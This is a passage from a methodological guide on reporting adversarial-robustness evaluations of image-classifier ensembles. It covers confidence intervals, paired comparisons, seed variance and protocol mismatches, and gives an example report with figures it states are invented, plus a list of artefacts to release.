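For the 11% that Zhang and colleagues measured on 100 images, the square root is √(0.11 × 0.89 / 100) = 0.031, so the margin is about ±6 points, or 5% to 17%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples and percentages near zero, is the 6% to 19% mentioned earlier. With 1,000 images the margin would be about ±2 points, and with 10,000 about ±0.6.

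Zhang and colleagues report their result as 11.3 ± 2.5%, where 2.5 is the standard deviation over ten runs on the same 100 images. It reflects the randomness of the model and the attack, not the choice of images. Researchers should state what each ± measures.

Comparisons between two models are more precise if both face the same images. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, model A withstands every attack on 520 and model B on 490. Treating the samples as independent gives a difference of 3.0 ± 4.4 points, which is inconclusive. But if both models survive on 460 images, only A on 60 and only B on 30, the images on which they differ give

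$$\frac{60-30}{1000}\pm\frac{1.96}{1000}\sqrt{60+30-\frac{(60-30)^2}{1000}}=3.0\pm1.9\text{ points}.$$

Readers can do this calculation only if the evaluator publishes the result for every image.

Retraining the same ensemble from another random seed can also change the result. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports averages of three runs, with spreads of around 0.1 points. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8 points in certified robustness over ten seeds, and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst. Certified and measured robustness can behave very differently, so an evaluator can't predict from either result how much a new ensemble will vary. Three training runs, each retraining every member, are a sensible minimum. Developers who can do only one run should say so, and nobody should report only the best of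 several.

Differences in protocol can matter more than any of these intervals. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63 ± 0.76% robust accuracy for a randomised CIFAR-10 model, above the RobustBench leader's 73.71%. The two figures don't belong in one ranking, because the paper used AutoAttack's rand version with 20 draws per step and RobustBench does not accept randomised models. The paper gives 71.29% as the best earlier result for such models, the same figure reported for DiffPure before a stronger attack cut it to 45.83%.

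The report should also give the compute used for training, prediction and attack. AutoAttack stops working on an image once an attack succeeds, so the compute it uses depends on the model. In Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests on the 13 held-out models, it used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image.

### An example report

The figures below are invented. They describe an ensemble of three adversarially trained networks and the four baselines recommended earlier, all tested on the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ℓ∞ 8/255. Compute is per prediction, relative to one member. The last column gives each baseline's difference from the ensemble in worst-case accuracy, with a 95% interval calculated image by image.

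| Model | Compute | Clean | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack | Black-box attacks | Any attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 3 | 86.0% | 53.1% | 50.4% | 58.2% | 49.8% | – |
| Its best member | 1 | 83.5% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 55.0% | 48.5% | −1.3 ± 2.0 |
| Ensemble without diversity term | 3 | 85.8% | 52.0% | 50.6% | 57.5% | 50.1% | +0.3 ± 1.7 |
| One larger network | 3 | 86.4% | 51.5% | 51.2% | 57.0% | 51.0% | +1.2 ± 1.9 |
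| One adversarially trained network | 1 | 84.0% | 49.6% | 49.3% | 55.6% | 49.1% | −0.7 ± 2.0 |

When all attacks are counted, the larger network is slightly ahead on both clean and robust accuracy, and the diversity term makes no visible difference. The ensemble would have ranked first under AutoAttack alone. None of the differences in robust accuracy is clear on 1,000 images, so the developers would need to test on the full test set before claiming an improvement.

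A second table records how they got these figures:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Knows all weights and the combination rule; any wrong label counts |
| Combination rule | Averaged probabilities |
| Adaptive attack | Reweighted member margins, 500 steps, ten restarts; 1,000 steps broke no more images |
| Black-box attacks | Square with 20,000 queries; transfer from a retrained copy of the ensemble |
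| Attack compute | 9,400 passes per image through each member, on average |
| Robustness curve | 78.9% at 2/255, 70.1% at 4/255, 49.8% at 8/255, 14.2% at 16/255 |
| Training runs | Three; robust accuracy 49.8%, 49.1% and 50.3% |
| Validity check | Largest change 8/255, measured from the original data set |

Carlini and colleagues advise against long tables of nearly identical attacks and prefer a few different attacks, each tuned to the defence. For an ensemble that can refuse to answer, they also ask for a curve showing how the refusal threshold affects clean accuracy.

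Along with the report, the evaluator should release:

- the exact weights of every member and baseline, including the repeated training runs;
- code that runs the complete ensemble, with installation instructions and library versions;
- the code for each attack, with all its settings and how the evaluator chose them;
- the adversarial images at full precision, with the script that checks them;
- a file listing, for each test image, whether the clean prediction was right, which attacks succeeded and the smallest successful perturbation found.
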